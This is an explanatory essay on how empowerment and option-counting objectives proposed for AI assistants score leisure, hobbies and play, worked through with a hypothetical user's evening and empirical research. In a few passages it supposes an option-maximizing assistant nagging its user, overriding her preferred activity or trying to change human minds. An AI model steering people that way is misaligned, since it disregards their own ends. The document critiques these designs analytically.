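# Leisure, play and activities done for their own sake under measures that count options

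## Doing something for its own sake, and measuring help by options

An option-counting measure scores a person's situation by how many different outcomes or goals the person could reach from it. Since about 2020, some AI researchers have proposed that an assistant should try to raise such scores. On this view, the assistant helps when it leaves a person able to do more. Leisure is an awkward case for the proposal because people often value an hour of rest, a hobby or a game for its own sake, and a count of what they could reach afterwards may not capture that value.

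Suppose Ada has one free evening. She can play the guitar, work through a unit of a bookkeeping course, or go to bed early. She has no concert coming up and no plan to improve; she just likes playing. The course would let her apply for jobs that are closed to her now, and sleep would leave her fresher tomorrow. She has an AI assistant that manages her calendar, messages and lights. To help her, it has to rank the three activities, at least implicitly, because the ranking affects whether it should remind her of the course deadline while she is tuning up, hold her messages, or dim the lights at ten.

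### Means, ends and where value comes from

The course is valuable to Ada mostly because of what it leads to. Philosophers call this instrumental value, and the usual examples are tools, money and chores. Final value is the value a thing has as an end, whatever it leads to. The evening with the guitar has final value if it is worth having even though nothing comes of it. The same activity can have both kinds of value. Ada may like the puzzle of a balance sheet, and the guitar may calm her before a hard week.

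Many writers say "intrinsic" where "final" would be more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* opens by describing intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that they do not. The distinction between ends and means is about how people value a thing, while the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic is about whether its goodness comes from the thing itself or from another source. So something can be good as an end and still get its goodness from outside itself.

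Ada's guitar playing looks like a case of this. Playing the same chords would do no good to someone who hated the instrument, so the goodness of Ada's playing seems to depend on her caring about it. It does not follow that she plays as a means to something else. Korsgaard warned that people who confuse the two distinctions tend to treat whatever is good because it is pleasant as a mere means to pleasure. On that view, the guitar is a device for producing a pleasant state, and an assistant would help Ada by finding a quicker way to produce that state.

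Korsgaard's argument has a weak spot in its use of the word "source", as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out in *A Distinction in Value*. A chess move is legal because of features of the move and the position, but those features count only because people adopted the rules of chess. Ada's interest might likewise be what makes playing valuable at all, while the features she values (the sound, the feel of the strings) belong to the playing. The value would then be intrinsic by the paper's definition, even though it depends on her interest. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Korsgaard that some final value is not intrinsic, but they prefer other examples, such as a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana. This disagreement matters little for the assistant, which needs to distinguish final value from instrumental value.

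In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) describes Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not simply for itself or for its effects, so "for the sake of something else" is too broad a definition of "instrumental". Similarly, if Ada's guitar had been her grandmother's and she played partly for that reason, her reason would not concern consequences. Langton also distinguishes valuing something from its having value: a miser values money for its own sake, but money's value is instrumental. Ada's report that she plays for the sake of playing is therefore good evidence of final value, but not quite proof.

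### Leisure, rest, hobbies, play

"Leisure" has a loose sense and a strict one. In *Citizen Science as Serious Leisure*, the sociologist Stebbins (2023) quotes Robert and Edward Skidelsky, who say that the word now means relaxation and rest, while an older conception reserves it for what people do for its own sake. The older conception goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished leisure from both work and recovery after work. In the loose sense, leisure is time free of obligation, together with whatever a person chooses to do in it. Even Ada's bookkeeping course could count if nobody is making her take it, though in the strict sense it would count only if she took it for the love of bookkeeping.

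Rest is stopping or slowing down to recover from effort, and sleep is the clearest example. Its value is mostly instrumental, but people sometimes enjoy it for its own sake, as when someone who is already fully rested stays in bed listening to the rain.

A hobby is something a person keeps coming back to in free time without having to. Survey researchers tend to define hobbies with a list. *Types of social networks and starting leisure activities in later life* used a survey in which older Japanese people chose from 20 items, including fishing, calligraphy, karaoke, pachinko, using the computer and growing crops. Anyone who chose at least one counted as having a hobby. Stebbins is much stricter. He separates casual leisure, which is short-lived pleasure that takes little training, from serious leisure, which takes skill, effort and some perseverance. Within serious leisure, he calls people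 amateurs if their activity has a professional counterpart and hobbyists if it does not. Ada is an amateur if she practises the guitar steadily, because there are professional guitarists. A keen mushroom gatherer would be a hobbyist. This section uses "hobby" in the everyday sense, which covers both.

Stebbins also lists lasting benefits of serious leisure, such as a feeling of accomplishment, the company of others and physical products like a painting or a piece of furniture. A person can therefore do something for its own sake and still benefit a good deal from it, as long as the results are not their only reason for doing it.

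Play is harder to define. According to *Reconciling Csikszentmihalyi's Broader Flow Theory*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi defined it in a 1979 essay as a subjective state in which someone has freely chosen to engage in an activity. On this definition, play depends on the player's state of mind, so an observer cannot always tell whether someone is playing.

Csikszentmihalyi also supplied the most useful of these words. An autotelic activity, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", is one whose reward lies in doing it. The University of Chicago Magazine recounts that "autotelic experiences" was the original name for what Csikszentmihalyi's team later called flow, and that the opposite term was "exotelic", for activities done for a reward. Surgery aside, Csikszentmihalyi regarded the activities under study as unproductive, as forms of adult play. (In machine learning "autotelic" means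 something else: the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.)

Whether an activity is autotelic depends on why the person is doing it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Experiencing the Autotelic* (2022), one person plays the stock market to make money and another to prove a skill at forecasting. They earn the same amount, but only the second has an autotelic experience. One could object that proving a skill is also a further purpose. In the passage's clearer example, one teacher teaches to turn children into good citizens and another because she enjoys being with children, though their classrooms might look exactly alike.

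These words overlap because each describes a different feature of what someone is doing. Leisure depends on freedom from obligation, rest on recovery, a hobby on habit, play on a frame of mind, and "autotelic" on the reason for acting. Ada's evening with the guitar is leisure, a hobby, autotelic and probably play. If she had promised to perform at a cousin's wedding and come to dread it, playing the same chords would be a chore. A surgeon absorbed in an operation may find the work autotelic, although it is not leisure.

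### Why anyone would count options

The best-known measure that counts options is empowerment, which the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005) for adaptive systems such as robots. Such a system needs a utility function, a rule that scores situations so that the system can prefer some to others. Designers had to build and adjust a new function for every task, and the researchers wanted one that would work for all tasks.

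Klyubin and colleagues looked for a common pattern in what different creatures seek. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to live and more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello had found that, other things being equal, positions with more available moves are better. The researchers concluded that all these cases involve striving for situations with more options and more potential for control.

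Counting available actions does not measure an agent's options, because different actions can have the same result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the book open at the same place. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from communication theory. They treated an agent's actions as a message sent into the world, and what its sensors register some steps later as the message received. Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that could pass from the actions to the sensors. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it later senses has zero empowerment. Where actions have reliable effects, each doubling of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach adds one bit. Those outcomes are the agent's reachable states, the future conditions of the world that its actions could bring about within the period considered. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say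 that empowerment restates an agent's options as control over its surroundings that the agent can sense.

Klyubin and colleagues were thinking about survival when they proposed empowerment as a measure. Natural selection works by killing, which is slow and wasteful, so an animal would benefit from a local signal that it is in a good position. They conjectured that having many options is such a signal. Empowerment was therefore a stand-in for instrumental value from the start, but it did not depend on what the options were for. In one of their illustrations, a creature lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Maximizing empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing in the dark is useful.

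### From robots' options to people's

Researchers moved from measuring an agent's own options to measuring someone else's because of a difficulty with helping. The standard approach is for an assistant to infer what a person wants from what the person does, and then work towards that. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this goes wrong when people do not act as the assistant's model predicts, or when their real goal is not among those the assistant considers. They proposed that the assistant instead raise the person's empowerment, without inferring the person's goal. In their opening example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the goal may open B instead, while one that raises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves the other two shut because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

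Du and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid, where blocks hemmed in a simulated person and only the robot could move them. With the person boxed in at the centre and a list of two possible goals, one of them correct, the guessing robot succeeded every time, and the person needed about 2.6 steps on average. With the empowerment robot the person also always arrived, but took 4.8 steps. The guessing robot's success rate fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 percent when the list contained every square on the grid. It typically failed by pushing a block onto the square the person was heading for. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no new information. So guessing is better when the assistant has a short and correct list, and empowerment is safer otherwise.

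Ada's assistant is surely in the second position. It might notice that she opened the course page twice this week, conclude that she wants to study, and start nagging her. An assistant that protects her options would instead keep her enrolment from lapsing and the evening free, then leave her alone. This helps her without requiring a theory of what she is after or asking her questions. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) make that case for programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, since a stream of clarifying questions would interrupt their work. The researchers trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time.

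Other versions have the same motive but use a different measure. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions and does not dictate the best outcome. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, find control measured in bits too far removed from what people mean by power. They count, roughly, the goals a person could attain, and define a goal as a set of states that the person might like the world to be in. Wanting to play the guitar for a while does not obviously fit that definition. The experiments do not help much here, because success in both the grid and the coding study meant that somebody reached or finished something. Neither tested how the assistant treats a person who is already doing what she wants.

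In the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that a safe AI need not learn human values in detail, because it "simply needs to empower us". He answered "yes and no" to the question of whether such an AI would want people to care less about video games and fun in general. It might in time try to change some aspects of human minds, he wrote, but much of fun seems to be related to empowerment anyway, as most popular kinds of video game suggest. One commenter replied that people want fun "as an end in itself", and that such an AI would want its user to pile up resources and never spend them. Cannell granted that a long planning horizon favours saving over spending, and suggested relying more directly on learned human values for the short term.

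If Cannell is right about fun, a count of options might capture the value of Ada's evening indirectly, through any control or skill she gains from playing. If the commenter is right, part of that value lies in the playing itself and would be there even if the evening left her options unchanged. A score based only on what she could do next may not capture that part.

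## How an option-counting measure scores an hour of leisure

Scoring Ada's evening takes a formula and a list of the states she could reach. In the formula for empowerment, A stands for whatever Ada might do, the input of a channel, and S′ for the resulting state of the world, its output. Mutual information, written I(A; S′), is the amount by which knowing the input reduces an observer's uncertainty about the output:

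I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information depends on how often Ada takes each action, and empowerment is the largest value that any pattern of choosing could produce from her present state s:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to counting outcomes. An observer who knows the action then knows the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) remains. Entropy over n outcomes reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all are equally likely. Ada could make them equally likely by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among those at random. Her empowerment is therefore log₂ n, where n is the number of states she can reach. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment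 as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the same result for systems without noise, and warns that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three choices an evening, a 30-day month allows about 200 trillion sequences, so any practical assistant would have to approximate.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, which gives it zero empowerment. Similarly, if Ada knows a hundred songs but the world is the same the next morning whichever one she played, the songs count as a single option. If one of the agent's actions led to a different state, its empowerment would rise to one bit. An agent that picked actions at random would take that action only once in a hundred tries, and the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is higher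 because it is a channel capacity, which reflects the best use anyone could make of the options, however rarely anyone makes it.

### Ada's evening in bits

This example counts the states Ada can reach within a month, starting the morning after she spends an evening playing the guitar. She has three independent yes-or-no choices to make that month: whether to visit her sister, whether to repaint the kitchen and whether to run a local race. The evening leaves all three open and adds none, so she can reach 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, which is 3 bits.

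Tonight's unit is the last one she needs before the course deadline. If she finishes it, she can take a bookkeeping job, and each of the eight states can then come with or without the job, which makes 16 states, or 4 bits. If she is already well rested, an early night leaves her with the same eight states as playing the guitar.

If she is instead exhausted and fighting off a cold, only sleep keeps all eight states. Without a proper night's sleep she will fall ill and miss the race, which leaves four. Studying would not help, because in her condition she would fail the unit.

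| Evening | States if rested | Bits | States if exhausted | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Course | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Early night | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

So rest can score well, but only for what it restores. If Ada likes lying in bed and listening to the rain, her enjoyment adds nothing to the 3 bits.

Each further course Ada takes gains less than the one before, but it still scores higher than playing the guitar. Suppose each course opens one more job, and that Ada can hold only one job at a time. Each course then adds 8 states. The first takes her from 8 to 16 and gains 1 bit, the second from 16 to 24 for 0.58 bits, and the third from 24 to 32 for 0.42. The hundredth gains little more than 0.01 bits. The guitar gains exactly zero, so an assistant that always backs the higher score would not back playing it until Ada ran out of courses. If she were too tired to study,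 the assistant would back sleep over the guitar.

At the opposite extreme, suppose Ada is dying and will not live until morning. Whatever she does tonight, the same state follows for her, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) puts the capacity at zero in that case. Playing the guitar, working on the bookkeeping unit and going to bed early therefore all score the same. I doubt that many people would rate them equally, since the bookkeeping unit is now pointless and playing is as good as it ever was. A measure that counted states of the whole world, including those after Ada's death, could still give credit for a farewell letter, but not for the guitar unless somebody was listening.

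These results depend on three conditions. The first is that only states have value, not what happens between them. The score for the guitar would change if the assistant valued the playing itself.

The result also depends on the assumption that playing leaves Ada's recorded state unchanged. That assumption is often false, because leisure can restore, train or connect people in ways that raise the score.

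Finally, time has to be scarce. If Ada could do the last unit tomorrow just as well, an evening with the guitar would leave all 16 states within reach and tie with studying. The guitar scores lower only because it takes an evening that Ada could have used for something the measure counts.

### The guitar as a ninth outcome

An obvious fix is to add "playing the guitar" to the list of outcomes. Ada then has nine outcomes within reach after an evening of playing, and her score rises from 3 bits to about 3.17 (log₂ 9).

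But the score is 3.17 bits whether or not she ever plays the guitar. If a string broke, the score would fall by 0.17 bits, and a new string would restore it. So the assistant has a reason to keep the guitar in working order, but none to let her play it undisturbed. Replacing the string would not change tonight's ranking, because the guitar also stays on the list if she spends the evening on the course, which scores 4.09 bits for 17 outcomes.

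This follows from the "max" in the formula, and *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) emphasizes what an agent "could" transmit. The pattern of choosing that attains the maximum is used to measure the channel. As Salge and colleagues point out, an empowerment-driven agent does not act according to that pattern. The measure therefore counts Ada's option to play but not her playing.

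### Counting menus in welfare economics

Economists reached a similar measure from a different starting point. They usually evaluate a choice by the option the person ends up with. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, who wants to be a civil engineer. The usual method gives the same result whether she chose engineering from many careers or had no other career open to her. Many people think she is freer in the first case, and some economists have tried to measure how much freer.

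Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, approached the problem with axioms. They wanted to rank menus, meaning sets of available options, by the freedom each menu offers. They assumed that the ranking is consistent (if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B as C, then A offers at least as much as C) and imposed three conditions:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom. If Ada can only play the guitar, she is as free as if she can only study.
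- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, never changes how they rank against each other.

The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions ranks menus by the number of options in them. Ada's evening can illustrate the proof. The first condition implies that {guitar} ties with {course}. If we add sleep to both, the third condition implies that {guitar, sleep} ties with {course, sleep}. The same step shows that all menus of two options tie, and the second condition implies that each of them beats a menu of one. Adding another option to both sides extends the result to menus of three, and so on. Pattanaik and Xu called this the "naive principle of simply counting". Taking the logarithm of the count doesn't change the order, so counting ranks situations exactly as empowerment does when there is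 no noise.

The condition on single-option menus is the main reason the measure doesn't depend on what the options are. Foster weakened the conditions one at a time. If a second option is only required never to reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, on which all menus tie. If the third condition also holds only for adding options and not for removing them, the new possibilities are rankings by the number of options up to some limit, beyond which further options make no difference. None of these rankings depends on what the options are.

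That condition has some merit as a claim about freedom, since a person with one option has no choice, whatever the option is. But Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, objected that one option might guarantee food and basic liberties while another means starvation and severe restrictions, and she did not think the two should have equal weight. She also quoted Pattanaik and Xu's own criticism that their third condition ignores how similar the options are. Under that condition, two bookkeeping jobs in neighbouring offices add as much to Ada's menu as a bookkeeping job and a year at sea.

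Pattanaik and Xu used the condition to rank menus by the freedom they offer. It is plainly wrong as a claim about how well Ada's evening goes, but they never offered it as one. The problem arises when an assistant uses such a ranking to decide what would help her. The usual economic method considers only the option a person picks, whereas counting ignores that choice, so two evenings with the same menu score the same whatever Ada does with them.

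### Measuring what people actually do

It might seem better to measure the options that Ada uses. Myers and colleagues did something like this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, with a quantity they call effective empowerment. It drops the "max" and looks at how the person and the assistant really behave:

E(person, assistant) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead that later time tends to be. When γ is 0.99, it is about 100 steps away on average.

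*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who maximizes potential empowerment, the original kind, climbs to the peak and stays there because every trail starts from it. One who maximizes effective empowerment walks down the trails, taking different ones on different occasions.

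Effective empowerment measures how much a person's actions reveal about later states. Suppose Ada plays the guitar every free evening. An observer who already knows that the evening is free learns nothing from her choice, so the mutual information for that decision is zero. If she tossed a coin to choose between playing and studying, it could be up to one bit. A devoted amateur would therefore score lower than someone undecided. When Ada does play, the evening counts only for what it changes afterwards.

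Myers and colleagues do have a theorem that connects their measure to what people want. They model the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she takes better actions more often than worse ones, and does so more reliably the larger a number β is. Write J for the reward she gets on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e for the constant 2.718. Then, if γ is close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √E

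Effective empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward. If an assistant makes E four times as large, the bound doubles, but the average reward doesn't have to rise, since it may already have been well above the bound.

The theorem rests on two further assumptions that both matter for Ada. It assumes that the person's rewards are uniformly distributed over states, so that before anyone knows her, she is as likely to care about one state as any other. It also assumes that she can eventually reach every state.

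The average in J runs over all the reward functions a person might have, but Ada has only one. If she mostly wants to play the guitar, an assistant could raise the guaranteed minimum for the average person while making her worse off, and the theorem would still hold. Ji and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and rewards that favour no direction, potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to whatever reward turns up. Where the likely rewards are lopsided (as real people's wants surely are), a highly empowered state may give no such ability. With continuous states, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the help it gives is arbitrarily small.

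If Ada can eventually reach every state and the assistant looks far enough ahead, one evening hardly matters. But the assistant favors the course over the guitar because Ada has only one evening before the deadline, so the theorem is strongest when she doesn't have to choose between them. Because its rewards attach to states, the theorem also has no term for playing the guitar unless someone has defined "Ada is playing" as a state.

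Myers and colleagues warn that maximizing empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal closes off other options. Their example is a couple who want a child, though having one will leave them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant should not hinder the couple. Ada's case is milder, because playing closes off only the other uses of her evening. It is unknown how often such conflicts would arise in practice, because Myers and colleagues tested their method only with simulated people.

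### Counting goals

The metric that Heitzig and Potham proposed in August 2026 counts goals, which are sets of states, and gives partial credit for those a person may fail to attain. C(g) is her capability to attain goal g. It equals 1 if the world is already in one of the goal's states. Otherwise it is, in effect, the probability that she gets there, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is

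I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. They suggest ζ = 2. A person who can choose for certain between two outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, each outcome contributes (1/2)² = 1/4, the sum is 1, and she has 0 bits. When she can attain any of k goals for certain, the formula gives log₂ k, so Ada's eight states give 3 bits again if each is a goal and one ignores the delay.

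This metric differs from empowerment when people make mistakes. If Ada is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and has 8 options, she gets the one she wants about 51 percent of the time, and her power is 1.08 bits. With 16 options she succeeds 33 percent of the time and has 0.80 bits, so the course would now lower her score. Heitzig and Potham prove that the best number of options in this model is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or roughly six here. An assistant built on their metric would therefore stop adding courses at some point, but it would do so because Ada makes more mistakes when she has more options. The metric would still score playing the guitar the same as anything else that leaves her options unchanged.

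Heitzig and Potham also do not want the assistant to maximize strictly, because their metric will almost certainly leave out some important aspects of power. As a safeguard, the assistant picks each action with a probability that grows with its score, and a parameter called the degree of maximization controls how steeply it grows. In the simplest case, Ada is the only person, she chooses without error, and only tomorrow's power matters. If the parameter and the formula's other weights are all 1, the probabilities are proportional to the numbers of goals. The assistant would then back the course on half of her rested evenings, and the guitar and an early night on a quarter each. With the parameter at 5, it would back the course 94 percent of the time. Choosing this way also protects the guitar, but it protects an evening of staring at the wall equally well.

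### What goes into a state

All these numbers depend on how someone describes the world, so the same evening can get different scores. I counted one bookkeeping job. If the description listed ten employers separately, the course would open ten alternatives, and Ada would have 8 × 11 = 88 states, or 6.46 bits. If it recorded only whether she has a job, and she already has one, the course would add nothing and score the same as the guitar.

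Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this can distort the metric or invite manipulation. Their earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), warned against making every state a goal, partly because the set of goals would then behave badly whenever someone refined the model of the world. It also required that no state in a goal be reachable from another state in the same goal. "Playing at eight o'clock" could meet this requirement, but "playing for an hour" could not, at least if each minute of play is a state, because playing at 8:00 leads to playing at 8:01.

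Suppose the description of a state also included the past, so that having played tonight was part of tomorrow's state. After an evening with the guitar, Ada could still reach eight states, each now including the fact that she played, so she would still have 3 bits. Only the count before the evening begins would rise. Without the record she can reach 16 states in all, because the eight that follow the guitar or an early night are among the 16 that follow the course. With it she can reach 8 + 16 + 8 = 32, or 5 bits. Recording what she did makes her options this afternoon look more varied, but gives the assistant no reason to prefer that she play.

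The appendix by Heitzig and Potham also lets a goal be a whole path, a sequence of states starting from the present one. Ada can then aim at "an hour of guitar and then bed", which is closer to how people think about their evenings. The power formula becomes recursive. It adds 1 for the present state to a discounted total for the paths that lead on from it, then takes the logarithm. That 1 is the same in every state, whether Ada is playing guitar or waiting for a bus.

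## Leisure that restores, trains or connects

The 3-bit score for Ada's evening with the guitar depends on the assumption that playing changed nothing else in her life. Someone who favours counting options can reply that leisure often gives people more options later, and that the measure would count this benefit if the assistant looked far enough ahead.

This reply depends on how leisure affects people, and much of the research can't separate cause from correlation. An assistant comparing Ada's evenings needs to know what would change if she played. A correlation between play and health doesn't show this, because healthy people may play more.

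### Switching off after work

Psychologists who study recovery from work use "detachment" to mean that someone stops thinking about the job in free time. Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work*, describe the usual explanation of why it helps. Work uses up mental and physical resources, which recover once the demands stop. A person who worries about work all evening may sleep badly and start the next day tired, and if this keeps happening, the strain builds up.

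Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah pooled 91 samples with 38,124 employees. People who mentally detached more from work reported less exhaustion, better sleep and higher life satisfaction, and did better at their main tasks. These associations were small to medium. Detachment had no significant average link with work motivation or with physiological signs of stress such as blood pressure. Employees who detached more also tended to be less creative, so an assistant that credited leisure with its effects on work might also have to count this loss in creativity.

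All of these are correlations, and *To Detach or Not to Detach?* (Sonnentag and Niessen, 2020) explains how they could mislead. A bad day at work puts people in a bad mood, which makes it harder to stop thinking about work. Detaching from work and being in a good mood would then go together even if detaching did nothing to improve mood.

In two laboratory experiments, Sonnentag and Niessen used short written instructions to ask some participants to think about a hobby or detach from work, and others to think about work negatively, positively or in no particular way. Both ways of detaching reduced negative feelings in both experiments and increased positive feelings in one. The benefit was particularly large compared with thinking negatively about work, and when people had finished the working day in a bad mood.

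This is causal evidence, but it concerns mood shortly afterwards, and the participants only thought about a hobby. It doesn't show that an evening of playing guitar gives anyone more options the next day. In some comparisons, thinking positively about work improved mood more than detaching from it did. So an assistant that encouraged Ada to play guitar only to improve her mood might do better to remind her of a compliment from her boss.

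Sonnentag and Niessen note that people can detach from work without trying when something else absorbs them. This suggests that if Ada played to be fresh for work, she might keep thinking about work and recover less than if she played for its own sake. The experiments did not test this.

### Hobbies in later life

Mak, Noguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Hobby engagement and mental wellbeing among people aged 65 years and older*, followed people for much longer, using three rounds of survey answers collected over four to eight years. They combined surveys of 93,263 people in 16 countries, about three fifths of whom lived in Japan. They defined hobbies as activities that people do for pleasure in their leisure time, including crafts, reading, games, gardening and volunteering. Outside China, the share of people with a hobby ranged from 51 percent in Spain to 96 percent in Denmark. In China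 it was 37.6 percent, but that figure covered only social hobbies.

The main analysis compared each person with the same person at other times, so fixed differences between people, such as genes or past habits, could not produce the result. Having a hobby was associated with fewer depressive symptoms (a pooled coefficient of −0.10), better self-reported health (0.06), more happiness (0.09) and higher life satisfaction (0.10). In a second analysis, having a hobby predicted all four outcomes later, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point.

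These methods are much better than a single survey, but nobody assigned people to have hobbies or go without, so a change that the surveys didn't record could still explain the results. If a man's wife falls ill, he may give up his allotment and become unhappy because of her illness, and it could look as though losing the hobby had caused the unhappiness. Mak and colleagues adjusted for the changes they had recorded, including participants' own illnesses and difficulties with daily activities.

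A later study, *Hobby engagement and all-cause and cause-specific mortality risk*, examined survival among 79,464 people aged 50 and over in 19 countries. Longer life would be the biggest contribution a hobby could make to an option count, because a person has no options after death. This effect is also especially hard to establish, because illness can make people give up a hobby long before they die.

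Even if every association that Mak and colleagues found were causal, an option count would measure only part of the benefit. Better health lets people travel and take on more, and depression can keep them at home, so both could change the count. Happiness and life satisfaction would change it only if they affected what options people had. Of the four associations, the one with health was the weakest, although health perhaps most obviously affects what a person can do.

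Mak and colleagues also cite a proposal that hobbies share the same "active ingredients", so that one type is about as good as another for a population's mental health. If that also holds for Ada, an assistant interested in her mental health could replace the guitar with gardening and expect no loss, though Ada would surely notice one. She might not even get the health benefit, because the evidence is about hobbies that people do for pleasure and may not apply to one she took up on her assistant's advice.

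Other people are a more direct source of options. Mak and colleagues point out that hobby groups can provide social support and reduce loneliness. If Ada joined a band, the drummer might lend her a van or tell her about a job. The band would then score higher on the measure than playing alone in her kitchen, whichever she enjoyed more.

### Play as training

Kittens that wrestle presumably become better at real fights, and children who build dens learn what will hold up a roof. On this account, play is practice, and its value to an option count comes from the skills it builds. More recently, researchers have also asked whether people look for options while they play.

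*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The game offers no outside reward, yet 563 people made more than 1,000 attempts and nine found every element.

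The researchers scored each element by how many others it could help to make. This count is simpler than the channel capacity used in the original definition of empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 further elements and "alien" to only one. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate what a person might guess from the meanings of the words. They then compared each pair a player chose with a random pair that was also available. Players favoured combinations that seemed likely to lead to more elements (a coefficient of 0.38) and, to a lesser degree, elements they had seldom used (0.22).

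Discoveries that opened up many combinations also made people more likely to keep playing. Success by itself made them less likely to continue, perhaps because players like to stop after a success.

Empowerment was one of several influences on players' choices. When the researchers added a measure of how recently players had used each element, its coefficient was 1.76, far larger than empowerment's. This is partly because the game leaves elements from a failed attempt in the play area. Players might also seem to be looking for options when they just want to make something that works. To check this, the researchers compared successful choices with successful alternatives and failed choices with failed alternatives. Empowerment still predicted what people chose, but its coefficient was only 0.08. Brändle and colleagues say other strategies, such as setting out to make chicken soup, could also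 explain some of the behaviour.

They also ran an experiment with two smaller versions of the game. In one, 97 people saw ordinary words and pictures. In the other, 98 saw scrambled pictures with meaningless names, though the same rules decided which combinations worked. Empowerment predicted choices in the first version (0.30) but not in the second, so people seem to need knowledge of the world to tell which discoveries will lead to others. These results don't establish that more options make a game more fun, because the researchers measured choices and playing time, not enjoyment. Scrambling the pictures also made the game harder, and the researchers paid participants in both versions for finding new elements.

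*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a richer game, Crafter, in which players gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters. In the study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes with no goal and no visible score. In both age groups, players who explored more also had higher empowerment, which the researchers calculated from the results of each player's actions.

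Part of that correlation may come from the method. The total sums empowerment over all the situations in the game, and those a player never tried add little or nothing, so exploring more tends to raise the total. The study had no empowerment-seeking AI agents for comparison and did not test whether a desire for control caused anyone to explore.

Even on a generous reading, these studies help the reply less than they seem to, because someone can enjoy gaining control within a game without gaining any outside it. The 83 elements that "human" leads to exist only in the game. Making "human" doesn't get the player a job or a new friend, so an assistant that counts options in the player's life would measure almost no change. It could count the game's elements as well, but it would then need a way to compare a new element with a new job.

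### Where fun comes from and what it is for

Jacob Cannell argued more broadly in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that curiosity and even fun are "instrumental subgoals or manifestations of empowerment". The results from Little Alchemy 2 fit this fairly well. If Cannell is right, an assistant that seeks options for Ada is already seeking what made fun worth having.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objected in a comment that people want fun as an end. He saw two ways to read Cannell's claim. People might be born wanting empowerment and learn that fun helps them get it, or they might be born wanting fun because ancestors who wanted it tended to end up with more options and more descendants. Byrnes accepted the second reading and rejected the first. Children and animals do things for fun long before they have any reason to think it will be useful.

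On the second reading, evolution explains why people want fun, but they don't necessarily want it as a means to something else. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) compares this to anger. A quick temper may protect someone by teaching others not to cross them, but that isn't why the person gets angry. Cannell mostly agreed with Byrnes's second reading, though he still thought that fun probably emerges from the value of information and of having options.

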